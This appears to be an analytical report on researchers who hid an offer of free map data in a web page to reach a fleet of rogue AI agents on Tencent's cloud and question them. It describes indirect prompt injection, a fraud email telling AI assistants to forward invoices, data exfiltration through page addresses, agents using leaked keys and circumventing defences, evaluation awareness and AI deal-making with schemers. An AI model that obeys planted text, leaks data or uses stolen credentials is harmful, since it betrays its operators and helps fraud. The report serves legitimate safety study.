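The hidden text described a service where agents could request data from the web. Eicher and colleagues write that they advertised it as forwarding these requests to an agent that could operate a computer. The Chinese accounts describe a more specific offer. 字母AI describes a free, public AI that could look up Amap data for others, and 钛媒体 also describes a free service for getting data from Amap.

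Both versions offered the agents something they lacked, since an agent that can operate a computer can open an ordinary browser. The service also resembled intermediaries the agents were already using, such as Baidu's translation service and the page reader Jina.

A command would have been less likely to work than an offer. Developers train models to distrust instructions in web pages, and an order to drop the task conflicts with what the user asked for. An offer doesn't conflict with the task, so the agent can read it as information about a useful tool and decide to use the tool for the same reason it would use any other. Offers are also harder to filter out, because many web pages advertise services and an agent that ignored all of them would be bad at research.

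The agents' later behaviour gives this some support. They took up the offer but mostly refused when the researchers asked them to run particular commands in their sandboxes, according to 字母AI. The comparison is imperfect, because the commands would have revealed details of the sandbox, while a question about a park entrance gave away very little.

### What had to go right

FintecDaily reports that the team thought the idea was far-fetched. For it to work, an agent had to find the report, receive the hidden text along with the rest of the page, believe the offer and have some way to send a message. The researchers could control only the text, not the agents' searches, tools or network access.

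The plan's weakest point seems to be that it needed the agents' trust. The offer appeared on a page that exposed the agents' activity, named Tencent and described the tricks the agents had used against Amap. A person in the same position would probably wonder why anyone who published such a page was offering to help. The agents that wrote to the mailbox either didn't make this connection or didn't let it stop them. They may have had no strong reason to be suspicious if their only goal was a percentage and they didn't think the report was about them.

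Sending a message was probably the easy part, because even an agent with permission only to read the web can send almost any text by including it in the address of a page it requests. OpenAI's agents had posted on the German wiki this way, and the agents on Tencent's cloud already used the same method to return some of their results. An operator can prevent this by allowing connections only to a short list of approved sites. The messages that reached the mailbox imply that Tencent's sandbox had no such restriction, or had one with large gaps.

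About ten messages had arrived by the next morning, which shows that the method can work but not how often. Nobody outside Tencent knows how many agents read the hidden text and ignored it.

### The same method in attackers' hands

Security researchers call this technique indirect prompt injection. Someone steers a model by placing text in material it reads, without access to the user's instructions. This can work because the user's request and the contents of a web page reach the model as parts of one long text. Developers mark the parts and train the model to treat them differently, but it doesn't always do so.

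Criminals use the technique too. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a fraud that the email security company Sublime Security observed on 22 October, two weeks after the exchanges with the agents. The fraudsters sent invoices for about $88,000 to financial controllers, in emails that appeared to come from the heads of the controllers' own companies. The visible text was an ordinary swindle that offered a discount about to expire. Invisible text instructed any AI assistant that read the mailbox to forward the message, with the invoice attached, to an address that looked like that of the company's accounts-payable department. An assistant that obeyed would have moved the false invoice closer to payment without the controller deciding anything.

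Sublime tried the email on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised it as an injection and advised reporting the message. Trent doesn't report that any of them forwarded the invoice. Because models responded differently, it is risky to generalise from the agents on Tencent's cloud. Other agents might have ignored the Swarmchasers' offer or warned their operator about it.

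The fraudsters' instruction relied on the victim having let the assistant read and send the company's mail. The Swarmchasers' text contained no order and required no access to anyone's accounts. But it also reached the agents through material they had gone to for another purpose, it was invisible to a person checking the same page, and it misled the agents about who would read their messages. Antipov treats the episode as a demonstration of the risk of prompt injection, which seems right whatever the researchers' reasons were. If a criminal had planted the same offer, the agents would have had no obvious way to tell the difference.

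Text for AI agents already appears on pages with no connection to security research. FintecDaily's article on the case ends with a bracketed line inviting AI agents to contribute structured data. The article doesn't explain what the line is for.

### Earlier texts planted for AI systems

Other researchers had planted text to see whether an AI system would react before the Swarmchasers did. In 2024 Reworr and Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, described a trap for hacking agents in *LLM Agent Honeypot*. A honeypot is a computer that its owner exposes to attack to study the attackers. Theirs returned text containing instructions for a language model, such as a request to run a particular command. An ordinary attack program would ignore this text and a person would take longer to respond, so a fast, fitting response pointed to an AI agent. In about three months they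 recorded more than eight million attempted attacks but only eight potential agents, two of which the project later counted as confirmed.

*Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) reports on a test that comes closer to the Swarmchasers' method. It ran from 12 to 23 April 2026 on the website of the computer scientist Martin Monperrus. Each time a visitor loaded one of the pages, the site added one of three hidden texts at random, in white letters one pixel high. All three asked AI agents to contact an address and include their own name and a code that identified the text they had read. The name was the harder test because the visitor had to understand the request to fill it in.

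The site logged 48 requests from outside. The results list 11 of them as partial confirmations because they included the code, but another table in the same results lists only 10. No request included both the code and a real name. One visitor gave its name as "claude" but left out the code.

Even the partial confirmations may overstate the response. Most came from GPTBot and Baiduspider, the crawlers that OpenAI and the Chinese search company Baidu use to collect web pages. Crawlers routinely follow addresses they find in a page, and they don't need a language model to do so. *Prompt Injection Experiment* gives this explanation for several visits by another crawler, Bytespider, but credits GPTBot with carrying out the instructions. Yet GPTBot left the name blank or sent back the placeholder for it, as a program would if it had simply copied the address. The results don't rule out that a model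 was involved, but they give little reason to assume so.

The experiment also bears on whether an offer works better than an order. One of the three texts was a plain sentence promising the author's full profile to agents that contacted the address. It drew two partial confirmations, the fewest of the three. A text that imitated an internal system message drew six, and one that imitated the formats in which models call their tools drew three. But these numbers are tiny, and if most of the visitors were crawlers copying addresses, the wording can't have mattered much. An agent that isn't looking for a computer scientist's profile also has little reason to respond to an offer of one, whereas the Swarmchasers offered what the agents had been seeking for days.

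The experiment ended when an unknown person reported the hidden text to the company hosting the website, as a violation of its rules.

The messages in the Swarmchasers' mailbox would have passed Monperrus's harder test. The senders asked about particular places, and at least one answered questions and later compared the data it received with its own. A crawler that only follows addresses can't do that. Software that could understand the offer had evidently read it, though the messages don't show which model wrote them or whether every sender belonged to the fleet.

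### Was this the first contact with a rogue fleet?

Eicher and colleagues say that, as far as they know, they describe the first case of an outside party communicating with a running fleet of rogue agents. Under their definitions, the earlier public incidents involved swarms, not fleets, so any contact with the first known fleet would be the first of its kind. The broader claim, that this was the first such contact with any large group of rogue agents, is more interesting and also seems to hold.

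In the earlier incidents, outsiders studied what agents had left behind. No agent is known to have answered the outsiders who wrote the wiki report or the volunteers whose searches Axios described in September, and the METR and Redwood investigators worked from transcripts. In the Tencent case, the outsider's note of 5 October was meant for the agents' operator, and no reply is known.

FintecDaily calls the case the first two-way communication between humans and AI agents running unsupervised on the open internet. This claim is much broader than the researchers' more cautious one, and probably wrong. The agents in Reworr and Volkov's honeypot had already reacted to text written for them, although a computer command barely counts as a reply. In the British hacking test earlier in 2026, an agent had pressured a real software developer. If the developer wrote back, a person outside the test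 was already corresponding with an agent that had gone beyond its task.

In October, outsiders noticed a large group of misbehaving agents while it was active, found a way to reach it and got answers. This was new, although companies or security firms may have done something similar before without publishing it. The agents had no common channel, so the Swarmchasers could only hold separate exchanges with individual runs, and one run's answer didn't represent the others.

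## The mailbox and the exchange of messages

An agent that took up the hidden offer sent a request to a web address the Swarmchasers had set up, naming a place on Amap and asking for data about the place's entrances. The address was on a separate domain that didn't contain the group's name, so an agent couldn't have recognised the researchers from it. If the exchange worked, a reply appeared some time later, often with questions about the agent itself.

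### How the mailbox worked

The mailbox used codes to keep its conversations apart. In the exchange at the start of Eicher and colleagues' report, every message from either side carries the code 6c22cd77. Software often generates such codes at random from the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f. Eight characters allow about 4.3 billion combinations, so two conversations would hardly ever get the same code. The researchers needed these labels because they couldn't reliably tell senders apart by internet address. The agents reached the web through a shared proxy, so requests from several runs could seem to come from one machine.

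The agents probably had to return to the mailbox to check for replies. One of them told the researchers that its sandbox had no direct connection to the public internet, and an outside service can't normally send anything to a program in such a sandbox. The agents already collected results from their drop boxes this way.

The offer was partly true. It promised that an agent able to operate a computer would handle the requests, and a Claude agent did help run the service. At least one agent that wrote in got real data from Amap. The offer didn't mention the researchers, who read the requests and used their replies to ask about the agents' tasks, environment and operator.

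It is less clear how the researchers and Claude divided the work. The printed messages are labeled only "Us", which could mean either. Claude may have looked up the data and drafted the Chinese text while the researchers decided what to ask, but that is a guess. The slow replies suggest that a person was involved. One agent waited 82 minutes for its data and another got no reply for 45 minutes, while Claude working alone would probably have answered within minutes.

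### About ten requests

DoNews reports that the mailbox held ten messages by the morning after the first one arrived. 钛媒体 reports about ten requests, which may be a different count. An agent that asked for help and then answered two rounds of questions would have sent three messages, so the ten messages could have come from fewer than ten agents.

Each request was about the entrances of a single place, as expected, since each run worked on one question. Two of the places, Chengdu Zoo and World Park in Beijing, are slightly surprising because the preliminary report listed both among the fleet's successes. An agent that came to the mailbox from that page may already have had at least part of its answer. Perhaps it was checking the figure against Amap, or its fetch tool had returned only part of the page. Either way, the choice of places fits the idea that agents found the report while searching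 for such figures.

Another agent asked about Mochou Lake Park in Nanjing. This was the agent that got no reply for 45 minutes, and FintecDaily reports that it then obtained the data on its own from a stored copy. The park isn't among the five places for which the public traces show a success, so this was probably a sixth success. The agent evidently treated the mailbox as one more method to try and moved on when it didn't work.

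Some of the questions the agents received may have come from a journalist rather than the researchers. In the headline of The New York Times' *Agentes de IA chinos se unieron al grupo de agentes de IA* (2026), the Spanish version of an article about the case, the reporter claims to have chatted with the agents. If the reporter sent them live messages through the mailbox, this must have been on 7 or 8 October, since the first agent made contact on 7 October and the fleet's recorded activity ended the next day.

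The mailbox received only ten messages from a fleet that worked on 216 places, and the agents that sent them were not a random sample. A more suspicious agent would not have written, so the friendly tone of these messages may not be typical of the fleet.

### The exchange of 7 October

The first printed message in thread 6c22cd77 is from the researchers, at 22:21:42 UTC on 7 October, which was 06:21 the next morning in China. They asked in Chinese which model they were talking to, whether it was communicating with other agents, and if so, where. The thread must have started earlier, because the researchers had no known way to write to an agent that hadn't contacted them. Their later reply also refers to three points the agent wanted to verify.

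The agent answered at 22:28:24. It described itself as an automated research agent whose operator was checking a public fact, the number of entrance labels for a scenic spot on Amap. It wrote that the fact would be used only to answer a factual question and that nothing sensitive was involved. The published reply does not name a model or mention any other agents, so it answers neither of the published questions. The researchers cut part of their message when they published it, and the agent may have been responding to something in that part.

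At 23:50:36 the researchers thanked the agent and sent results for its three points. In the same message they asked about its environment and included two standard commands for it to run. `uname -a` prints the operating system's name and version and the machine's name, and `ps aux` lists the running programs. The researchers could have learned a fair amount about the sandbox from the output.

In its second answer, at 23:57:29, the agent wrote that there were six entrance labels and that the raw data from the mailbox completely matched what it had found through an "independent channel". It declared its task complete. It described its environment in general terms, as a restricted cloud sandbox called "Tencent hysandbox" with internet access only through a proxy, and declined to give further details. The agent had therefore used the mailbox to check the number against another source, but it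 didn't identify that source or explain when it had got the data.

The first answer took 6 minutes and 42 seconds, and the second took 6 minutes and 53 seconds. The researchers took 82 minutes to send the data after the first answer, so the second answer came almost 96 minutes after the first printed question.

The simplest explanation is that one agent kept its task open for at least an hour and a half. The second answer thanked the researchers "again" and confirmed points the agent had raised before, so whatever wrote it had access to the earlier exchange. But a second run with the first run's notes could also have written it.

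Even if the task stayed open for the whole hour and a half, the agent may not have worked continuously. The software around an agent can pause the model while it waits for a reply and resume later from the saved conversation. The times in the thread would look the same either way. They also don't show when the run began, which must have been before 22:21, or how long it continued after the agent's last message.

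The similarity between the two delays may well be a coincidence, and it does not show that the agent checked the mailbox at regular intervals. With regular checks, each delay would depend on how soon the next check came after the question, so two questions sent at arbitrary moments would usually have different delays.

### Data first, then more questions

As far as the printed messages show, the agent had received no data when the researchers asked their first questions. For the second round, the researchers sent the results and the new questions in one message and asked the agent to answer only if it was willing, so it could have taken the data without replying.

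The researchers gave the agent the data without waiting for it to run the commands, which meant giving up their main means of pressure. The agent might have disclosed more if they had held the data back. But an agent that needs to satisfy someone to finish its task also has a reason to invent an answer. Giving it the data removed that reason, although models can make things up without that incentive.

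In an interview with 岳, Elasky gave a different reason for helping the agents. He said the researchers wanted future AI agents to consider them trustworthy, because people might one day need to reach an agreement with such agents. This assumes that later models will learn about the exchange, for instance from published accounts in their training data, but they would also learn from those accounts that the friendly service was a trap.

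According to DoNews, the researchers found that agents said more when addressed in Chinese and offered help. This is plausible, since the agents were working on Chinese questions about a Chinese map. But with so few conversations, it is hard to know whether the language, the offer of help or neither made the difference.

The researchers also asked the agent to remove all confidential information, such as keys, tokens, passwords and cookies, from its answer. The output of `ps aux` often includes the full command that started each program, and people sometimes put a password or key in such a command. An agent that copied the output unedited could have sent Tencent's credentials to strangers.

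This precaution worked only if the agent could recognise a secret. It may also have made the agent more wary, because a stranger's message that asks for system details and mentions passwords looks a lot like an attempted theft, even if it says to leave the passwords out.

### What the agents refused to disclose

The agent in thread 6c22cd77 cited security when it declined to give details of its programs, routes and network configuration. Most of the other agents that the researchers asked to run commands also refused. According to 钛媒体, agents admitted at most that they were in a restricted sandbox on Tencent's cloud and reached the internet through a proxy.

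In its answer, the agent called the proxy "MITM", short for "man in the middle". Such a proxy decrypts the traffic passing through it and encrypts it again before sending it on, so its operator can read the contents. Companies use these proxies to inspect what leaves a closed network. If the agent's description is correct, Tencent could have recorded everything the agents wrote to the mailbox and received, although there is no public sign that anyone there noticed the exchange at the time.

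The refusals seem odd next to the fleet's other behaviour. Its agents had run their own programs in a security scanner's browser, and some had tried other companies' keys, yet most of them would not run a harmless command in their own sandbox for someone who was helping them. Training may explain the difference, because developers teach models to be careful when outsiders ask about the systems they run on. A request to run `ps aux` and send back the result is an obvious warning sign, while loading a map page through an unusual service looks more like ordinary research. The agent in thread 6c22cd77 also had nothing to lose by refusing, because it already had its data.

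The agents were more open about what they were doing, but their answers were general and inconsistent. They knew they were in a sandbox. Some thought they were in an evaluation or benchmark (a standard test for models), while others believed they were answering a user's question. Some identified themselves as Claude. Several insisted that they did not touch sensitive data, much as the agent in thread 6c22cd77 had done without being asked. The researchers suspected this phrase came from the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before it starts work. True or not, these statements would have done little to help an outsider identify the operator's team or the model.

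Some agents firmly denied belonging to a fleet. 钛媒体 quotes one that wrote, in Chinese, "I am a single session, not the fleet you are investigating." FintecDaily describes agents that said they were assistants with their own task and were not working with any other AI. These denials are consistent with the researchers' findings, because an agent that sees only its own task cannot know how many others are working on similar ones.

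The words "you are investigating" are more surprising, because they imply that this agent knew it was writing to the people behind the report, or at least to people investigating a fleet. It may have worked this out from the page where it found the offer, or the researchers' questions may have made it clear. So the disguise either did not work on every agent or did not last through the whole conversation. The agent kept writing anyway, which suggests that it cared less about who ran the mailbox than the researchers might have expected.

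### The thanks

Press accounts emphasized the agents' politeness, but they quote thanks from only one conversation, thread 6c22cd77, and both 钛媒体 and Elasky refer to a single agent. This is too little evidence for FintecDaily's statement that the agents always replied with thanks once they had their data. The researchers did find the agents' requests polite in general. 岳's interview describes the thanks as a "thank-you email" that the agent had sent specially. If this was the message from 23:57, as seems likely, it was an ordinary reply in the thread and also contained the agent's refusal.

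Elasky pointed out that thanking the researchers brought the agent no benefit. According to DoNews, the researchers were unsure how to interpret the thanks. The politeness might have taken time away from the task, or it might have had no downside for the agents, but the researchers found it touching.

A fairly mundane explanation for the thanks is that language models learn to write from human texts, in which people who accept help usually say thank you, and developers then train the models to be courteous. Adding a line of thanks also takes almost no extra computation.

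The agent's reason for replying is less clear, since it already had its result and could have finished. Developers also train models to respond when someone asks them a question, and that habit may have been enough. The mailbox depended on agents replying, because the researchers could not make an agent come back once it had its data.

The researchers had little time to ask more before the fleet's activity ended. One of their later messages encouraged agents to pass the mailbox on to others, but Elasky said the project ended before anything came of it. Antipov reports that the researchers afterwards admitted the deception and closed the service. It is unclear whether they admitted it to any of the agents or only to the readers of their report.

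## How far the agents' answers can be believed

A language model answers questions about itself using the text in its current session and what it learned in training. It can't directly observe the people who started it or the machine it runs on. It can repeat the operator's name if its instructions include it, and it can read the machine's name if a command prints it. Without that information, it will usually answer anyway, because it has learned what such answers sound like. So an agent that described itself to the Swarmchasers may have checked, read the answer somewhere or made a plausible guess, and its message would look the same in each case.

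The agents' prompts, reasoning and logs might show which of these happened. The researchers had none of these records, and Elasky told 岳 that many details therefore remained unconfirmed. The researchers could only compare the agents' answers with the traces the fleet had left in public, mostly before anyone questioned it.

### Where they were running

The agent in thread 6c22cd77 said it was in "Tencent hysandbox". The drop boxes and the proxy's label point to the same place, so the answer is almost certainly right. Whether it adds anything to that evidence, as Elasky suggested, depends on how the agent knew.

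The agent could have taken most of this answer from the preliminary report without examining its surroundings, because Perez and colleagues name both Tencent and hysandbox-ats in their list of key findings.

But the agent could also have found out for itself. The sender doesn't normally see the label that the proxy adds to outgoing requests, but the drop boxes recorded it, and the agents used drop boxes to collect their results. The agent also called the proxy "MITM" (man in the middle), a detail that isn't in the list. A program can detect that a proxy is decrypting its traffic, because the certificates it receives for different websites all come from the proxy's operator instead of the usual issuers. This detail therefore looks more like an observation than the rest of the answer does, but many companies inspect traffic this way, so it could also have been a guess.

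The Swarmchasers had already published the sandbox's name and its link to Tencent when they asked about them, so a correct answer couldn't show that the agent knew either from its own environment. Nor could it show that the sender belonged to the fleet, because someone's personal AI assistant, sent to summarise the report, might have read the same details and applied them to itself. The requests for entrance data are better evidence of membership, because few other agents would have had a reason to ask for it.

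### The agents that called themselves Claude

Some agents told the researchers they were Claude, and some added that they were running in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for using Claude as a coding agent. They can't simply have picked this up from the preliminary report, because Perez and colleagues date the first "claude" tag on one of the fleet's scans to 23:36 UTC on 30 September, four days before the report existed. The report also said that the fleet was almost certainly not Claude, so an agent that had read that part and still called itself Claude was contradicting it.

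Perez and colleagues counted 211 scans tagged "claude" up to 4 October, about a tenth of all the scans they had. Of the 211, 202 came on 4 October itself. DoNews gives about 19%, but this is a share of the tags, and the figures probably differ because many scans had no tag.

The tags don't independently confirm what the agents said in the mailbox. Eicher and colleagues found that once Claude has identified itself in a session, it uses that name in its tags. Another model that has called itself Claude may well do the same. A tag is therefore evidence of the name an agent was using for itself, which could have been wrong from the start.

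To get around this, the researchers compared the style of the agents' code with that of known models. Models have habits when they write programs, such as how they name things or what they do when a step fails, and an agent that is wrong about its name will still have those habits. According to 钛媒体, the closest matches were Hy4, a Tencent model released as a preview in late August, and GLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The preliminary report had reached the same result. But the researchers became slightly more cautious about the agents that identified as Claude, calling them "likely mistaken" in the full report after writing "almost certainly not Claude" in the preliminary one.

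### Why a model might give another model's name

The simplest explanation is that the agents had been told they were Claude. DoNews reports that the researchers considered whether the software running the agents contained the sentence "You are Claude Code". People can connect Claude Code to other companies' models, which then receive instructions written for Claude, with little to contradict them. This would explain why some agents named the program as well as the model. It would not explain why others gave different answers, unless the agents ran in different software.

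The name could also come from training. A model has to learn its name from examples its developer provides or from the system prompt. But the web contains many conversations in which an assistant introduces itself as Claude or ChatGPT, and some developers train their models on the output of a competitor's model. If the developer provides few examples and the prompt doesn't mention a name, the model may give the name that appears most often in similar conversations in its training data.

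A 2025 experiment suggests that models can be poor at identifying themselves. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues asked ten models whether they had written particular texts, and then which model had written each one. Only four of the ten ever named themselves as the author, and their accuracy was rarely better than chance. The models strongly favoured the GPT and Claude families when naming the author. Recognising one's own writing differs from stating one's name, and a model with a clear system prompt would do much better at stating its name. But the bias towards two famous families would make sense if models without better information fall back on familiar names.

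FintecDaily writes that the agents lied about their identity as a form of strategic disguise. That would require an agent to know it was a model other than Claude and to have a reason to hide it, and nothing in the record shows either. The tags also make this explanation less likely. The agents chose them for their own scans, when nobody had asked who they were, and agents trying to pass as Claude would probably not have left the name out of four tags in five.

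### What the comparison of styles cannot settle

This kind of comparison finds the closest match only among the models the researchers included, so it would still produce a match if the fleet ran on a model they had left out. The result also points to two models from different companies rather than to one. Models trained on similar material, or on each other's output, can share habits, and the instructions an agent receives can change how it writes.

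The fleet may also have contained more than one model, since people who evaluate models usually give the same questions to several of them. If so, a comparison across the whole fleet could miss a model that ran only a minority of the agents. Some of the agents that called themselves Claude could have been Claude, even if other models wrote most of the code.

Tencent's public statement does little to identify the model behind the agents. Tencent said it was testing third-party models, not Hunyuan. That fits GLM and conflicts with Hy4, which belongs to the Hunyuan family, but it doesn't rule out Claude, which is also a third-party model for Tencent. The wording in The Straits Times, agents "used to evaluate third-party models", could even mean that the agents were doing the testing. The insider in 观察者网 says more clearly that the agents under evaluation were not built on Hunyuan. If that is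 true, either GLM is the better match or the resemblance to Hy4 has some other cause, such as shared training material. If it is false, Tencent has something to correct. Code style alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but Tencent could settle the matter by publishing a list of the models.

### Test or user's question

The agents disagreed about whether they were in a test or answering a user's question. The agent in thread 6c22cd77 gave another explanation, that its operator was "verifying" a fact.

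Given Tencent's statement, the agents who spoke of a test were very likely right. 钛媒体 reports that the researchers suspected the test was connected to Hy-LifeSearch, an internal search benchmark that Tencent lists in the document describing the Hy4 preview. Tencent hasn't disclosed what the benchmark contains, but the name would suit questions about zoo gates and hospital entrances. A company that has built such a benchmark for its own model would naturally run competitors' models on it too.

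The agents who gave the right answer may not have known more than the others. Test questions often imitate what users ask, and if the instructions had plainly called this an evaluation, most of the agents would presumably have said so. It seems more likely that the agents inferred the purpose from clues, such as the sandbox or the odd precision of the question, and weighed those clues differently. The "verifying" operator may be an example. Evaluators normally have the answers already, so the agent had either taken this purpose from its instructions or supplied a reasonable-sounding one.

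Models can often tell a test from real use, but they make many mistakes. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 data sets and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. The score is the chance of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. Those models are now old, and current ones are probably better. Unlike the models in the study, the agents on Tencent's cloud had to judge their own situation in the middle of a task and explain it to a stranger.

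An agent could not have told whether Tencent would use its run only to measure the model or also to train it, because the two can look identical from inside the session. DoNews accepts the insider's claim that this was only an evaluation. It concludes that no reward was pushing the agents towards shortcuts or polite thanks, so these were the models' own habits. There may have been no such reward during these eleven days, but the models had already been through a great deal of training, and their habits presumably come from that.

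### Only a public fact

Several agents insisted that they were checking public information and not accessing anything sensitive. Other agents in the same fleet had searched for leaked keys and used one to get data from Amap. 钛媒体 presents this as a contrast between the agents' words and their conduct, which is accurate for the fleet as a whole.

The agent in thread 6c22cd77 could have been telling the truth about its own task while knowing nothing about what other runs had done. Only seven scan reports contained credentials, and nobody has linked any of them to the agents that wrote to the mailbox. That agent never explained the "independent channel" it had used to check its result, so its methods can't be judged.

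The statement also describes only the information the agent wanted, not how the agent tried to get it. The number of entrances to a park is public, but so are the details and photographs that another agent obtained with a company's leaked key. That agent could truthfully have said the same thing about its data.

The researchers guessed that the phrase came from the system prompt. This is reasonable, because the agents used similar wording though they apparently weren't talking to one another, which suggests a common source, and Eicher and colleagues found that the agents seemed to share inputs. If the guess is right, the agents were repeating an instruction when they seemed to be describing their behaviour.

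The wording of the instruction would then matter a good deal. It might have been a limit ("use only public data"), in which case the operator had addressed access and the agents that used the leaked key had probably broken a rule. Or it might have been a reassurance ("this information is public and not sensitive"), which evaluators could include so that a cautious model doesn't refuse the task. An agent might even take that as permission to try harder. The researchers asked Tencent whether the prompt contained such a rule, and no public answer is known.

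The models could also have come up with the phrase themselves. An agent asking a stranger for help has an obvious reason to say that the request is harmless, and models trained on similar material could word this in much the same way without a prompt.

### A single session

One agent told the researchers that it was "a single session" and not the fleet they were investigating. By their definition, it could be both a single session and part of the fleet, since every member of a fleet is a single session. The agent may have taken "fleet" to mean a group acting together, and denied being part of one.

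The denial is weak evidence that the agents acted independently, since an agent that was coordinating with others might also have denied it. The researchers relied on the fleet's public traces, where they had found no sign that runs read each other's results or changed their methods together. DoNews nevertheless writes that Tencent's agents communicated with one another, but it gives no example, and the same article quotes Tencent's finding that there was no coordination.

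Some traces are harder to interpret. When the fleet resumed on 5 October, its first new program was nearly a copy of one that had produced an answer the day before. Its programs also began sending results for a different place, Beijing Wildlife Park, to a drop box from before the pause. A run that started from nothing would not have known the drop box's address. It could have found the old program on urlquery.net, where the source was public, and copied it, address included. Or the operator's software could have given it material from earlier runs, which would fit the researchers' view that the agents shared inputs. Neither explanation requires the agents to have messaged each other, but a run that uses another run's program and drop box is less isolated than the phrase "a single session" suggests.

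The researchers' scanner and drop boxes might also have missed messages that agents left for each other inside Tencent's network. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents left their messages in a store of software packages inside the company's own network. Only Tencent could check for something similar on its cloud, and its review reportedly found no coordination. Elasky told 岳 that in earlier research he had seen AI systems cooperate strategically over channels that carried very little information, and that in some swarms a test message sent by accident had been enough to start it. The lack of evidence therefore doesn't prove that the agents weren't coordinating, but the fleet's results don't look like those of agents that were helping each other. A working method for obtaining the entrance shares would have been worth passing on, yet only five runs are known from the public traces to have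 obtained them.

### The page that led to the mailbox

The agents that wrote in had most likely found the mailbox through the preliminary report. The researchers later encouraged agents to pass the address on, but Howard-Jones told 岳 that this had no real consequences. Most or all of the senders had therefore probably received at least part of a page that discussed Tencent, the sandbox, the word "fleet" and whether the agents were Claude. The researchers asked about these same subjects. They had no comparison group of agents that knew nothing of the report, and the agents that never wrote might have said quite different things.

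The wording of the questions could also have skewed the answers. The researchers asked one agent whether it was communicating with other agents and, if so, where. Such a question reveals what the questioner suspects, and a model may deny it or play along. An open request to describe the last few steps of its work would have revealed less. With about ten messages in total, the researchers had little chance to test whether different wordings changed the answers.

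Researchers could still test some of this without Tencent's help. They could put Hy4, GLM and Claude into a similar sandbox, give them a question about a zoo entrance, and let them read the preliminary report in half of the runs before asking who and where they are. If the models claimed to be in Tencent's sandbox only after reading the report, the claim in thread 6c22cd77 would lose most of its value as evidence. The same runs would show how often each model calls itself Claude without being told to, which Eicher and colleagues had already begun to examine.

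## The risks and ethics of deceiving running agents

The Swarmchasers deceived the agents about who ran the mailbox and why. An agent that took up the offer of free Amap data could believe it was writing to an ordinary data service, so it never got to decide whether to talk to investigators. The researchers did send data, and the agent in thread 6c22cd77 found that it matched another source, so 钛媒体 is too harsh in treating the offer itself as a lie. They were less reliable with the agent that asked about Mochou Lake Park. FintecDaily reports that it gave up waiting for them.

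The messages that Eicher and colleagues printed contain no lies beyond the initial deception. The researchers asked openly about the agent's environment, told it that it didn't have to answer, and didn't invent a reason for asking. But the initial deception still mattered, because an agent that thinks a helpful service is asking may well answer a question that it would refuse from an investigator.

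Nobody knows whether lying to a language model can wrong it. The operator has a clearer claim to being wronged, because the details of a sandbox belong to whoever runs it, and the Swarmchasers questioned Tencent's system without Tencent's consent. Other people have tricked commercial agents in ways that cost the operator much more. Microsoft Research recounts how Wall Street Journal journalists fooled an AI running a vending machine, partly with forged official documents, until it gave away snacks and agreed to deals that lost money. The Swarmchasers took no goods or money, and any loss to Tencent would have come from what its agents disclosed.

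### Keeping a bargain with an AI

Elasky had justified helping the agents as a way to earn the trust of future agents, with whom people may need to make agreements. Other researchers were already working out what such agreements would require.

In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris consider "schemers", AI systems that pretend to share their developers' aims while pursuing their own. An early schemer may be too weak to take power and may expect its developers to replace it soon with a model that has different goals. It would then gain little by waiting, and might agree to reveal its aims or do useful safety work in return for later receiving something it values. Such deals are difficult because the developers can't easily check whether the AI has done its part honestly, and the AI can't easily tell a real offer from a test, since developers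 often invent situations to see how a model will behave.

Lukas Finnveden's *Being honest with AIs* (2025) deals mainly with the AI's side of this problem. A developer that lies to its models whenever lying is useful may be unable to make them a believable offer when it needs to. Yet a complete ban on deception would rule out many safety tests. Finnveden therefore looks for narrower commitments, such as a promise never to lie in specially marked messages, which would still let the developer use invented scenarios elsewhere.

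The Swarmchasers did part of what these proposals call for. They delivered the data before the agent had answered their second set of questions, and the agent could check it immediately. A scheming AI would find a deal much harder to trust, because it might wait years for what it was promised and would have to rely on the word of whoever made the promise. That person's identity would therefore matter, and the fake mailbox concealed who the Swarmchasers were. A future model that reads about the case could reasonably conclude that these people keep their promises but also disguise themselves.

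An agent has few means of telling one group of strangers from another, so a trick by volunteers could make it doubt a sincere offer from its own developer. The volunteers also can't promise the agent much, because they don't decide whether a company stops a run, retrains a model or deletes it.

*We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls for more decoys to detect rogue agents. One commenter suggested that people should also commit to not eliminating the agents they detect, presumably because an agent that expects to be deleted has good reason to hide. But operators would have to make that commitment, and it would be strange for them to make it about an agent that was still doing damage.

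Deals also have critics. In the discussion at *Elias Schmied's Shortform*, another LessWrong page, one participant objected that if people make concessions only to frightening AIs with leverage, they give AIs a reason to acquire leverage they would otherwise not have wanted, such as bioweapons. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the mailbox, since the agents threatened nobody and got help by asking. But the mailbox did reward agents that were trying to get around another company's defences, which is a smaller version of the same problem.

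None of this was at stake for the agents on Tencent's cloud. As far as anyone can tell, they were pursuing a percentage and had no hidden aim to bargain over. The researchers were building a reputation for dealings with quite different systems, which may never learn of it.

### The message that agents were to pass on

In one of their later messages, the researchers encouraged agents to forward the mailbox to other agents. This seems to have been the riskiest thing they did, and to have had little to do with the disguise. Elasky conceded to 岳 that the message could have accidentally set off cooperation among the agents.

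The fleet's agents had worked side by side for more than a week with no known way to communicate. To pass on an address, an agent would first have had to find or create a place where other agents would look. Agents could then have kept using that place to share anything else, such as a working route to Amap's figures or another company's key.

OpenAI's agents had needed little more than such a mailbox to start their message board in July. According to DoNews, the board began as a single directory that one agent created and others could also write to. The mailbox was probably safer than that directory, because its codes kept the conversations apart and the researchers controlled the replies. The danger was that the agents might have found a channel for spreading the mailbox's address.

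A group of agents can also behave worse than its members do alone. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which studies how AI systems interact, argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups. Anderson draws this lesson from OpenAI's swarm and two other cases. In the Tencent case, most of the agents refused to run a stranger's commands. They might have been less careful with a command that seemed to come from another agent on the same task, and the researchers had no way to find out beforehand.

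The two leads reply that nothing came of the message before the evaluation ended. This is true as far as anyone knows, but it mostly concerns timing. Neither man described a safeguard that would have contained the agents' cooperation if the project had run another month.

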